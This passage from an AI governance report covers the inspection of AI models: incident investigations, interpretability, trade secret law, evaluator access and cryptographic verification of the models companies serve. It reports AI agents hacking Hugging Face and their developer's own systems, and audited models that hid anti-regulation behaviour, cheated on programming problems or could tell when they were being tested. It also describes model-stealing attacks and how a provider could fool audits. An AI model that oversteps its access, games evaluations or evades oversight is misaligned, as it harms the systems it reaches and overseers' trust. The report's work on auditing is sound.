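The biggest gaps came from the agreed scope, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened, because its monitoring had failed to alert staff. The investigators did not assess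 why the monitoring failed. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that agents had exploited a weakness in the company's testing infrastructure weeks earlier. The investigators saw the record of what was apparently the first agent to gain administrator access in that earlier breach, but nearly all the data they reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

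More access to the model would have filled only some of these gaps. Investigators could have run the model again to find what set off the behaviour, and training records might have shown where the behaviour came from. To judge the safeguards, they would have needed the monitoring logs and permission to ask about them. A law on incident investigations should therefore let the investigator choose the questions and require the company to preserve its logs and a working copy of the model.

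### Interpretability as evidence

Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal calculations represent. Regulators would most like to use it to find out whether a model is honest, or why it rejected a particular applicant. Current methods are better at suggesting what to investigate than at answering these questions.

In one *AuditBench* case, a model criticised AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigating agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, showed activity related to AI governance and criticism of government. That prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. With each of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. In another case, the autoencoder pointed to competitive programming problems, where the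 model cheated, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

A model's internals may be more useful for judging how far to trust other tests. Because models may behave better when they recognise a test, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training probes to tell from a model's activations whether it is in a test or in ordinary use. A probe that does better than chance shows that the model has the information it would need to behave differently in tests, but not that it does so. The information may also be present even if a probe fails to detect it.

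None of these methods yet justifies certifying a model as honest or free of hidden aims. The lie detectors in Goyal and colleagues' study looked almost perfect until they were tested on a new kind of lie, and a regulator can't know in advance which kind a model will produce. A probe's alarm is better treated as a reason to investigate further. Before a regulator relies on such a tool for anything more, its developers should have to test it on models with known faults of kinds not used to develop it, and report how many of those faults it missed and how many sound models it flagged.

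## What inspection costs when the model is a trade secret

An auditor who reads a model's activations or training records sees information the developer keeps from rivals. That access could let a competitor learn a training method or a thief copy the weights. Somebody also has to pay the inspectors, and inspection may delay a product's release or lead to months of legal argument over what counts as secret. The company may also remove the most useful evidence from the report before the public sees it.

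### What the law protects

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. An EU directive of the same year sets a similar test. The weights of a closed model clearly pass, unlike published weights. A developer can also argue that its computing budget or an unreleased model's test scores are trade secrets, as a retailer can for the cut-off score in its hiring software.

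The law protects trade secrets from theft and breach of confidence, but a rival may still discover the same thing independently or by taking apart a product it bought. Trade secret law generally doesn't entitle a company to withhold a secret from a regulator, and the secret stays protected after the company shows it to an official who must keep it confidential. A US federal employee who reveals a trade secret without authority can go to prison for up to a year. That penalty covers few people outside government, so a statute that relies on private auditors needs its own penalty.

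The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. The agency could use the data to assess rivals' products and could release some of it to the public. Whether this was a taking depended on how the law protected each piece of data when Monsanto submitted it.

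| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No clear guarantee of secrecy | No |
| From then until September 30, 1978 | Secrecy for data the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 30, 1978 | Only limited secrecy, on terms Monsanto knew | No |

Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was to claim compensation, not to stop the agency.

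*Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (Yoo, 2024) discusses the case briefly and suggests that the government may have to pay each time a company hands over an algorithm under subpoena. The decision does not go that far. The Court was concerned with the agency passing secrets to others or using them to help rivals, and an inspector who keeps a secret does neither. A drafter can also reduce the risk of having to pay by stating, before companies submit anything, what the regulator may publish and who else may see it, because a promise of secrecy is expensive to withdraw later.

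Advance notice may not be enough, however. A federal appeals court held in 2002 that Massachusetts could not require tobacco companies to submit their ingredient lists on terms that let the state publish them, even though the companies knew the terms. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court treated permission to sell a dangerous pesticide as a benefit for which a company might give up some secrecy, but refused to treat permission to sell raisins that way. A law that forced developers to publish their training methods would therefore depend on whether courts saw permission to sell an AI model as such a benefit, a question that a law on confidential inspection would mostly avoid.

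xAI's lawsuit over California's training-data law, filed in December 2025, tested the limits of this protection. The summary that developers must post covers the data's sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that a summary would reveal one. The ruling left the final outcome open. It does suggest that a company needs to name a particular secret and explain how the law would expose it.

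### Trade agreements and the EU's powers

Trade agreements can limit when governments may demand source code from foreign companies. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, bars each country from requiring access to source code owned by a company from another member, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. Governments wrote such clauses partly because companies complained that China demanded their code as a condition of entering its market.

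The USMCA makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal case if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Canada could therefore ask OpenAI for code after an incident, but would find it harder to defend a rule requiring every American developer to file its code before selling in Canada. The clause doesn't limit what the United States can demand from its own companies. It is also unclear whether weights count as source code, since training, rather than a programmer, produces them.

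The source-code clause in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that the UK has joined, protects only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure, but it has no comparable exception for investigations. In October 2023 the United States stopped supporting a source-code clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. Anyone drafting rules outside the United States should check which trade agreements apply before giving a regulator routine access to code.

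The EU AI Act combines a power to inspect with a duty of confidentiality. Article 92 allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents don't establish whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, but must state its reasons and a time limit. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 78 requires officials and the experts they appoint to protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data, and delete the data when they no longer need it.

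The Act limits access more tightly for high-risk systems such as hiring software. National authorities may demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have found tests and documents insufficient. This order is sensible because most questions about hiring scores can be answered without the code. Its weakness is that an authority may not realise that the documents it received are incomplete.

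### Putting figures on the costs

Nobody has published an estimate of what it would cost an AI company if an evaluator took its secrets to a rival. Waymo's lawsuit against Uber gives a rough idea of the stakes. Waymo, a self-driving car company, accused a former engineer of taking its designs to Uber, and in 2018 Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million.

Outsiders may also attack an evaluator to get at its clients' secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

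METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes the organisation's precautions. Staff sort information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model may see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. They use approved devices, and new staff practise answering awkward questions. METR also has its security tested at least once a year. Its staff may comment on AI companies using only public information, so some of the best-informed outsiders can say little of what they know.

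Theft of the weights would be worse, because a copy of the weights is the product. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. But an inspection adds this risk only if it makes the weights easier to reach. In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try or copy the unreleased models.

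That assessment also has the best staffing figures. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and about fifteen interviews. The staff time comes to 27.5 person-weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Assessing five developers this way every quarter would occupy about 11 people full-time, which is a small team for a national regulator.

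Finding those people may be harder than paying them. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report, cites a Brookings Institution paper that found many agencies lacked both the technical ability to audit algorithms and the authority to demand code and models. The cost depends on the job. In March 2026, METR reported that one employee had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 in computing credits.

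These figures leave out much of the cost. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free tokens. Donors pay for the rest. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026, including risk assessment. Neither METR nor Anthropic has published how much staff time Anthropic spent on the assessment.

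No figure exists for how long inspections have delayed products. The public can also wait a long time for the findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 16 weeks later. It also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so 16 weeks would bring about as much progress as 32 weeks had previously.

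Disputes over secrecy add legal costs that nobody has totalled. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company for copying their books. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) recounts an early "epidemic of oversealing" by both sides. A judge denied every pending request to keep documents secret, but later let the parties try again with narrower redactions. Even then, the order ran to 21 pages. The case wasn't about inspection, but it suggests that a company's first list of secrets will often be too long. A law could require a reason for each redaction and let an independent official reject weak ones.

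### The autumn 2026 negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded with an open letter on September 18. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among dozens of signatories. As The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports, the letter asked for:

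- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
- access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results, and protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different views and specialities.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the companies privately asked for more control than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies held this position until at least October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

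Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that returning evaluators chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It said it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details and let evaluators say so when the cuts were large.

The companies have reason to worry about leaks, because an evaluator that works with several developers learns things that each would like to know about the others. One measure under discussion would have company employees watch the evaluators. This might stop someone from copying files, but an engineer would probably be less candid about a safety problem if a colleague were in the room. A company could instead log which files evaluators open and let them interview staff in private.

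The negotiators also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would slow the spread of secrets, but evaluators would still remember them when they moved on. It would also leave fewer of the already scarce experts available and make it harder to compare companies. A rule for individuals would do less damage than one for whole organisations, since METR could then send separate teams to Anthropic and OpenAI.

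On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR. It said that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, while Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions. The evaluators' access was very broad, but they still depended on Anthropic to grant it and to let them publish their findings.

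### What the redactions removed

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the effect. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

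Even so, inspection revealed to the public a discrepancy between Anthropic's public report and the private version, because an outsider had read both. Brinsa notes that the public report in August described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two, and the company acknowledged that the true figure could be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

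Readers still can't check METR's reasoning, and much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. On December 4, Anthropic declined to give the unredacted report to a UK House of Commons committee. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title, arguing that a reason to keep material from the public doesn't justify keeping it from Parliament. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

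Byrne is right that there are options between publication and silence. But Anthropic would have little legal recourse if a member revealed the contents in the House of Commons, because parliamentary privilege protects what members say there. A regulator's staff would be easier to hold to secrecy. The law could let them read the full evidence and publish their own judgement of whether it supports the evaluator's conclusions.

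Voluntary access can influence what an evaluator leaves out of a report, even before the company edits anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with several companies, acknowledges that METR relies on good relationships with them. METR contested cuts only when they met a relatively high bar, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is ordinary good practice. But an evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

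### The plan to inspect traders' code

US regulators had a similar dispute over secret software before large language models existed. In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed requiring firms that use algorithms to trade on futures markets to keep their source code in a repository and show it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena.

Trading firms objected that their code was among their most valuable assets and that hackers might steal it from the government. That fear was reasonable, because earlier that year officials had revealed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people from the federal personnel office. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner, argued that the plan removed the chance a subpoena gives owners to contest a demand before handing anything over.

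In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that would require staff to get either a subpoena or the commissioners' approval before obtaining code. Firms still objected, and Giancarlo became head of the agency the following year. The CFTC withdrew the plan in June 2020 and that December adopted three principles, which require exchanges to have rules to prevent and detect disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to orders before they can trade, and tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions.

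The case supports regulating conduct when conduct is easy to observe. An exchange records every order and can block a malfunctioning program within moments without knowing how it works. When a developer uses its own model internally, there is no equivalent of an exchange to observe the model's actions and block harmful ones. The dispute was also mainly about routine access to source code. The CFTC can still subpoena the code when it investigates a firm, so the withdrawal is not a precedent for denying regulators all access.

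### Why inspecting slot machines works

Gambling regulators routinely inspect secret code. In Nevada, a manufacturer needs a licence and must get each game approved before a casino can offer it. Regulators or independent laboratories examine the source code and calculate the share of bets the game will return to players, which must be at least 75%. They record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. An inspector on the casino floor can compare this fingerprint with that of the program in the machine.

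A simple machine might have three reels with 20 equally likely positions each, which makes 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations. If a bet costs one coin and the prizes for all the combinations add up to 7,200 coins, the machine returns

7,200 ÷ 8,000 = 90%.

An examiner who has the program can calculate this exactly. Someone who sees only payouts has to estimate it. If the payout on a single spin has a standard deviation of 10 coins, the 95% margin of error after *n* spins is

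1.96 × 10 ÷ √*n*.

The margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way after 10,000 spins, too wide to tell a lawful machine from a rigged one, but it falls to about two points after a million. Casinos keep meter readings of bets and payouts, so regulators can eventually detect a machine that doesn't behave like the approved program.

Checking the code shows what the machine should pay, including very rare jackpots, while checking payouts can reveal a fault or tampering after approval. Both checks work because the program is small, does one job and stays the same until the manufacturer gets a change approved.

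A language model has none of these advantages. If its vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts 900 tokens long, about the length of a CV, is

100,000⁹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁵⁰⁰.

No examiner could list all the sensible prompts a model might receive, and the weights don't contain a table showing which answers will follow. A regulator could use a fingerprint of the model to check that a company is running the version it submitted, but this would not show how that version behaves.

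Inspectors can abuse their access. Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, rigged slot machines in the early 1990s to pay out when someone inserted coins in a certain pattern. In 1995 an accomplice won $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City after Harris worked out how to predict the game's random numbers. Harris went to prison, and Nevada continued to inspect code. Regulators can reduce this risk by logging access and having a second person check an inspector's work.

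### How outputs can reveal secrets

A rival can use a model's outputs to copy some of its abilities, a technique known as distillation. The rival sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, all without needing to see the original weights. A company can therefore reveal something valuable by showing its outputs, though supporters of output rules often assume it can't.

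In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, for less than $500. They then spent less than $100 training a small Meta model on them. People who compared the resulting model, Alpaca, with the OpenAI model preferred each about equally often. Later researchers found that such copies often imitated the original's style more than its knowledge. Alpaca also depended on the Meta model, which Meta had already trained at much greater expense.

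A model's answers can transfer more of its ability to another model when they include its reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. One of these smaller models solved 72.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same base model through trial and error instead. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but a rival with the same outputs could have done something similar. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users.

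The probabilities that a model assigns to next tokens can also reveal part of its design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used data from OpenAI's API to recover the last layer of two older models for less than $20. That layer is a small part of a model, and OpenAI later changed its API to make the attack harder. But an auditor who asks for full probabilities would be asking for the kind of data that made the attack possible.

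Trade-secret law gives uncertain protection here because reverse engineering is usually lawful. But in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using software to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer might make a similar argument about mass copying of a model's answers. An auditor's legal position is simpler if the statute permits the queries and forbids using the answers for anything but the audit.

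How much an audit reveals depends on which outputs the auditor receives.

| What the auditor receives | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Selection rates for men and women | Almost nothing about the model |
| Ordinary replies | Some of the model's style and abilities, but customers can already buy these |
| Probabilities for every possible token | Better material for copying, and perhaps part of the design |
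| Full reasoning | How the model works through hard problems |
| Test scores for unreleased models | How fast the company is progressing, and where |

An auditor needs about 30,000 replies, none of them dangerous, to show that dangerous answers are rarer than 1 in 10,000. That is more than half the number Stanford used to train its Alpaca model, but a rival would have little use for leaked ordinary replies because it can open an account and collect its own. Checking compliance with the hiring rule exposes even less, because an auditor can calculate selection rates without seeing any of the model's replies.

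Output rules lose some of this advantage when the law needs evidence about models that customers can't use. METR assessed Anthropic using test scores, training metrics and interviews, without access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic still considered much of the evidence too sensitive to publish. A regulator enforcing an output rule on internal models would need to see similar material, so the rule would need the same confidentiality duties and limits on redaction as an inspection law.

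## Checking compliance without handing over the model

A regulator that tests a chatbot and finds no dangerous answers still has to know that the public gets the same chatbot. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that a customer of an AI service receives only text, and so can't tell which model wrote it or whether the company compressed the model more than it advertised. Inspection has the same problem, because a company could let an inspector study one model and serve another. An auditor who samples a company's logs also has to trust that the company didn't alter them.

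Companies have a reason to switch models even if they don't want to deceive a regulator, because a smaller or more compressed model costs less to run. There are five main ways to check whether a company has switched.

| Method | What it shows | What the regulator must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | Two files are identical | The company runs the file it fingerprinted |
| Protected area of a chip | Particular code and weights produced a result | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to attack |
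| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular calculation produced a result | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |
| Re-running logged requests | The logged answers fit the declared model | The log is complete |
| Comparing answers statistically | Two services probably run the same model | The company treats test requests like any others |

### Fingerprints

The digital fingerprints, or hashes, that Nevada's regulators use for slot machines also work for a model's weights. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the weights from a fingerprint or to make a different file with the same fingerprint. So a developer can publish a model's fingerprint without revealing the model. If an inspector later sees the weights, a matching fingerprint proves they are the ones the developer committed to.

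The same technique can protect logs. If a retailer that scores job applicants sent the regulator a fingerprint of its log every evening, it couldn't rewrite an old entry without being caught. It could still leave out an applicant from the start, so the law might also require it to give each applicant a receipt that an auditor can look for in the log.

Developers often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. A fingerprint of the weights also misses important changes to the retailer's instruction to the model or its cut-off score, so a hiring rule should require fingerprints of those too. The biggest gap is that a company can publish one model's fingerprint and run another.

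### Protected areas of a chip

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out everyone else, including the computer's owner. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how a user can check what is running inside one:

1. The provider publishes its source code and the fingerprint of the finished program.
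2. The hardware measures the program it has loaded and signs a certificate, called an attestation, with a secret key.
3. The user's software checks the signature and compares the certificate with the published fingerprint.
4. If they match, the user sends an encrypted prompt that only the program inside the enclave can read.
5. A public log keeps the certificates, so an auditor can check later what ran on a given day.

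The certificate is only as reliable as the chip, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. The approved program may also have faults. In autumn 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of those providers. Miller reports that one was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. This is a reason to examine the whole service and not only its certificates, though it doesn't prove that Phala's hardware failed.

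### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to test a model that its developer won't hand over, with questions that the auditor won't reveal. Their design has three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too big for the enclave, the developer can compress it inside one. The enclave certifies that the smaller version came from the original.
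2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's certificate. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a single result with the fingerprints of the model and the test.
3. **Use.** Members of the public send prompts to an enclave that accepts only a model with the right fingerprint. Each reply carries a certificate that links it to the audit result.

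The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Compressed model in the enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions: correct answers | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Summarisation: similarity to a reference summary | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat, hostile and ordinary chats: toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

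Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to compression and to a lower limit on how much text the model could process at once. The certificate would prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. A regulator should therefore require the developer to serve the exact version that passed the test.

The paper's prices imply that inference in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as ordinary GPU inference. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on a GPU, $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave, and $5.80 in the enclave, about 2.2 times the cost without one. The paper puts the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is the ratio between ordinary processors without an enclave and a GPU.

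Even at that ratio, a test of a million tokens would cost only $58. Speed was a bigger obstacle, because the enclave handled 1.84 tokens a second and the test would have taken more than six days.

Newer GPUs can run in a protected mode, which largely removes both problems. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that this mode reduced the amount of work Nvidia's H100 chips completed by 4% to 8%. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200, but 30% to 40% with unadjusted standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business, but Chrapek and colleagues' result for the older chip makes their figures plausible. The slowdown is no longer a good reason to refuse a test in an enclave.

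### A secret hiring test

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the retailer's software gives men and women with identical CVs the same treatment. The developer won't release the weights, and the auditor won't reveal the test CVs because the retailer could adjust its instruction to do well on them.

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, and the retailer publishes one of its instruction and cut-off.
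2. The auditor writes 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, along with a program that calculates the average gap in scores. The regulator approves both and records their fingerprints.
3. All three parties check the enclave's certificate. They then load the model, the instruction and the test.
4. The enclave scores the 2,000 CVs and releases one line: women scored 1.8 points lower on average. A certificate links this number to all the fingerprints.
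5. The retailer scores real applicants in an enclave too, and each score carries a certificate with the same fingerprints for the model and instruction.

The audit hides the model's weights from the auditor and the test from the retailer. Limiting the audit program's output matters as much as the encryption, because a program with unrestricted output could print the weights, while a two-digit number is too short to contain them.

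The result depends on the quality of the test, and matched CVs miss some kinds of bias. Secrecy makes a poor test harder to spot, because it produces as valid a certificate as a good one. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, recommend developing "meta-evaluations", which show that a private test measures what its owner claims. The regulator could try the auditor's test on hiring models with planted biases, as researchers do with other auditing tools.

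The certificates also don't cover anything outside the enclave. The retailer could score some applicants with another program, or its recruiters could ignore the scores. An auditor who only wants to compare selection rates needs a complete list of applicants and decisions, and an enclave adds little to that. An enclave is more useful when both sides have something dangerous or valuable to hide, as in a test of whether an unreleased model can help someone make a pathogen.

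### Proofs that don't depend on a chip maker

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing secret inputs such as the model's weights. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the company's hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main parts of such a proof.

The company first rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations between whole numbers. It then commits to the weights and every intermediate result with a kind of digital fingerprint, so it can't change them later. Most of the equations concern sums, because a model mainly multiplies and adds. A procedure called sumcheck tests a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the company sends a short polynomial, and the checker replies with a random number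 at which to evaluate it. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the company proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

A checker can expose a false claim by testing it at a random number, because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If a cheating company sends a false polynomial of degree 3, and the checker picks one of 2 billion numbers at random, the chance that the false polynomial matches the true one at that number is at most 3 in 2 billion. Real systems choose from far more numbers. Solberg puts the chance of error in any round of Sable, a system for proving the output of open-weight models, at about 1 in 10³¹.

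Proofs used to be far too slow for routine use, but two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic built one of them, FlashProve, with academic collaborators. The company's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the system and suggested that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, from 2024.

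| System | Model | Time to prove | Compared with running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | – |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches | 72 to 94 times the cost per GPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times as long |

FlashProve is about 43 times faster per token than zkLLM, although part of the gain comes from a newer chip. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify.

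FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg notes that by default each proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices that most chatbots make between likely tokens. Sable checks the whole reply, including those choices, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models.

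Both systems' proofs also cover a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary GPU arithmetic can give slightly different results between runs. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A proof about the whole-number version is therefore weak evidence about the original, and the company would have to serve the whole-number version instead.

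At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, proving the scores of all 10,000 of the retailer's applicants would cost at most $640. It would also take one GPU up to 11 days and produce up to 1.4 terabytes of proofs. An auditor could instead pick 300 scores at random and pay about $19 for their proofs. If the retailer had used a different model for 1% of applicants, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

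A company can also directly prove that a committed model achieves a claimed result on inputs an auditor chose, using the method described in *zkLLMPoT* (Xia et al., 2026). Proving most of the calculation for 512 tokens took 131 seconds on a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, testing 2,000 short CVs would take about three days, so the enclave is more practical for now.

A much faster method checks only part of each calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the company commits to all the intermediate results but reveals only those along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM's proof took 388 seconds. A single check could easily miss a small change elsewhere in the network, so a regulator would need to repeat it many times.

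### Re-running requests and comparing answers

An auditor can also rerun a random sample of logged requests on the declared model and compare the answers. The answers may differ even when the company is honest, because a model usually picks each token partly at random and GPU arithmetic varies slightly. *DiFR* (2025) removes most of the difference caused by random token choice by having the company and the auditor use the same random numbers. The method caught even subtle errors in how a provider had set up a model, but it still needs testing with speculative decoding, a common way to save time in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them.

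When answers still vary between runs, one re-run proves little. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes running each request several times and accepting the log entry if the median difference is below a set threshold. As the title suggests, more re-runs can't make up for a badly chosen threshold. If the threshold is too loose, a similar but cheaper model will pass.

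Re-running requests can expose a false entry in the log but not a missing one. To find missing entries, the auditor has to compare the log with another record, such as customers' invoices or applicants' receipts. If the model's weights are secret, the auditor can re-run the requests in a secure enclave, which keeps the weights hidden.

An auditor can test a model's identity without logs by sending the same prompts to the public service and to a trusted copy of the declared model, then checking whether the answers could plausibly come from the same source. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts for harmless differences in settings, then counts the answers that the declared model would have been very unlikely to give. In its main test, it stayed within its limit for false alarms on all 26 honest services. With a few hundred requests, costing a few cents, it could detect a provider that sent 10% of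 traffic to another model. Smaller substitutions are harder to detect, since 300 requests would include about 30 substituted answers at 10% but only about three at 1%.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider can defeat the comparison by recognising test prompts and sending them to the right model. The prompts therefore have to look like ordinary traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also assumes that the auditor has full access to a reference copy. Anyone can download one for an open-weight model, but the developer would have to supply one for a closed model. A regulator could require the developer to keep a copy of each approved model in an enclave, with a published fingerprint, and compare the public service with it every week. This would cost little and would catch large substitutions, but it would not catch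 a provider that cheats carefully.

### Agreements between states

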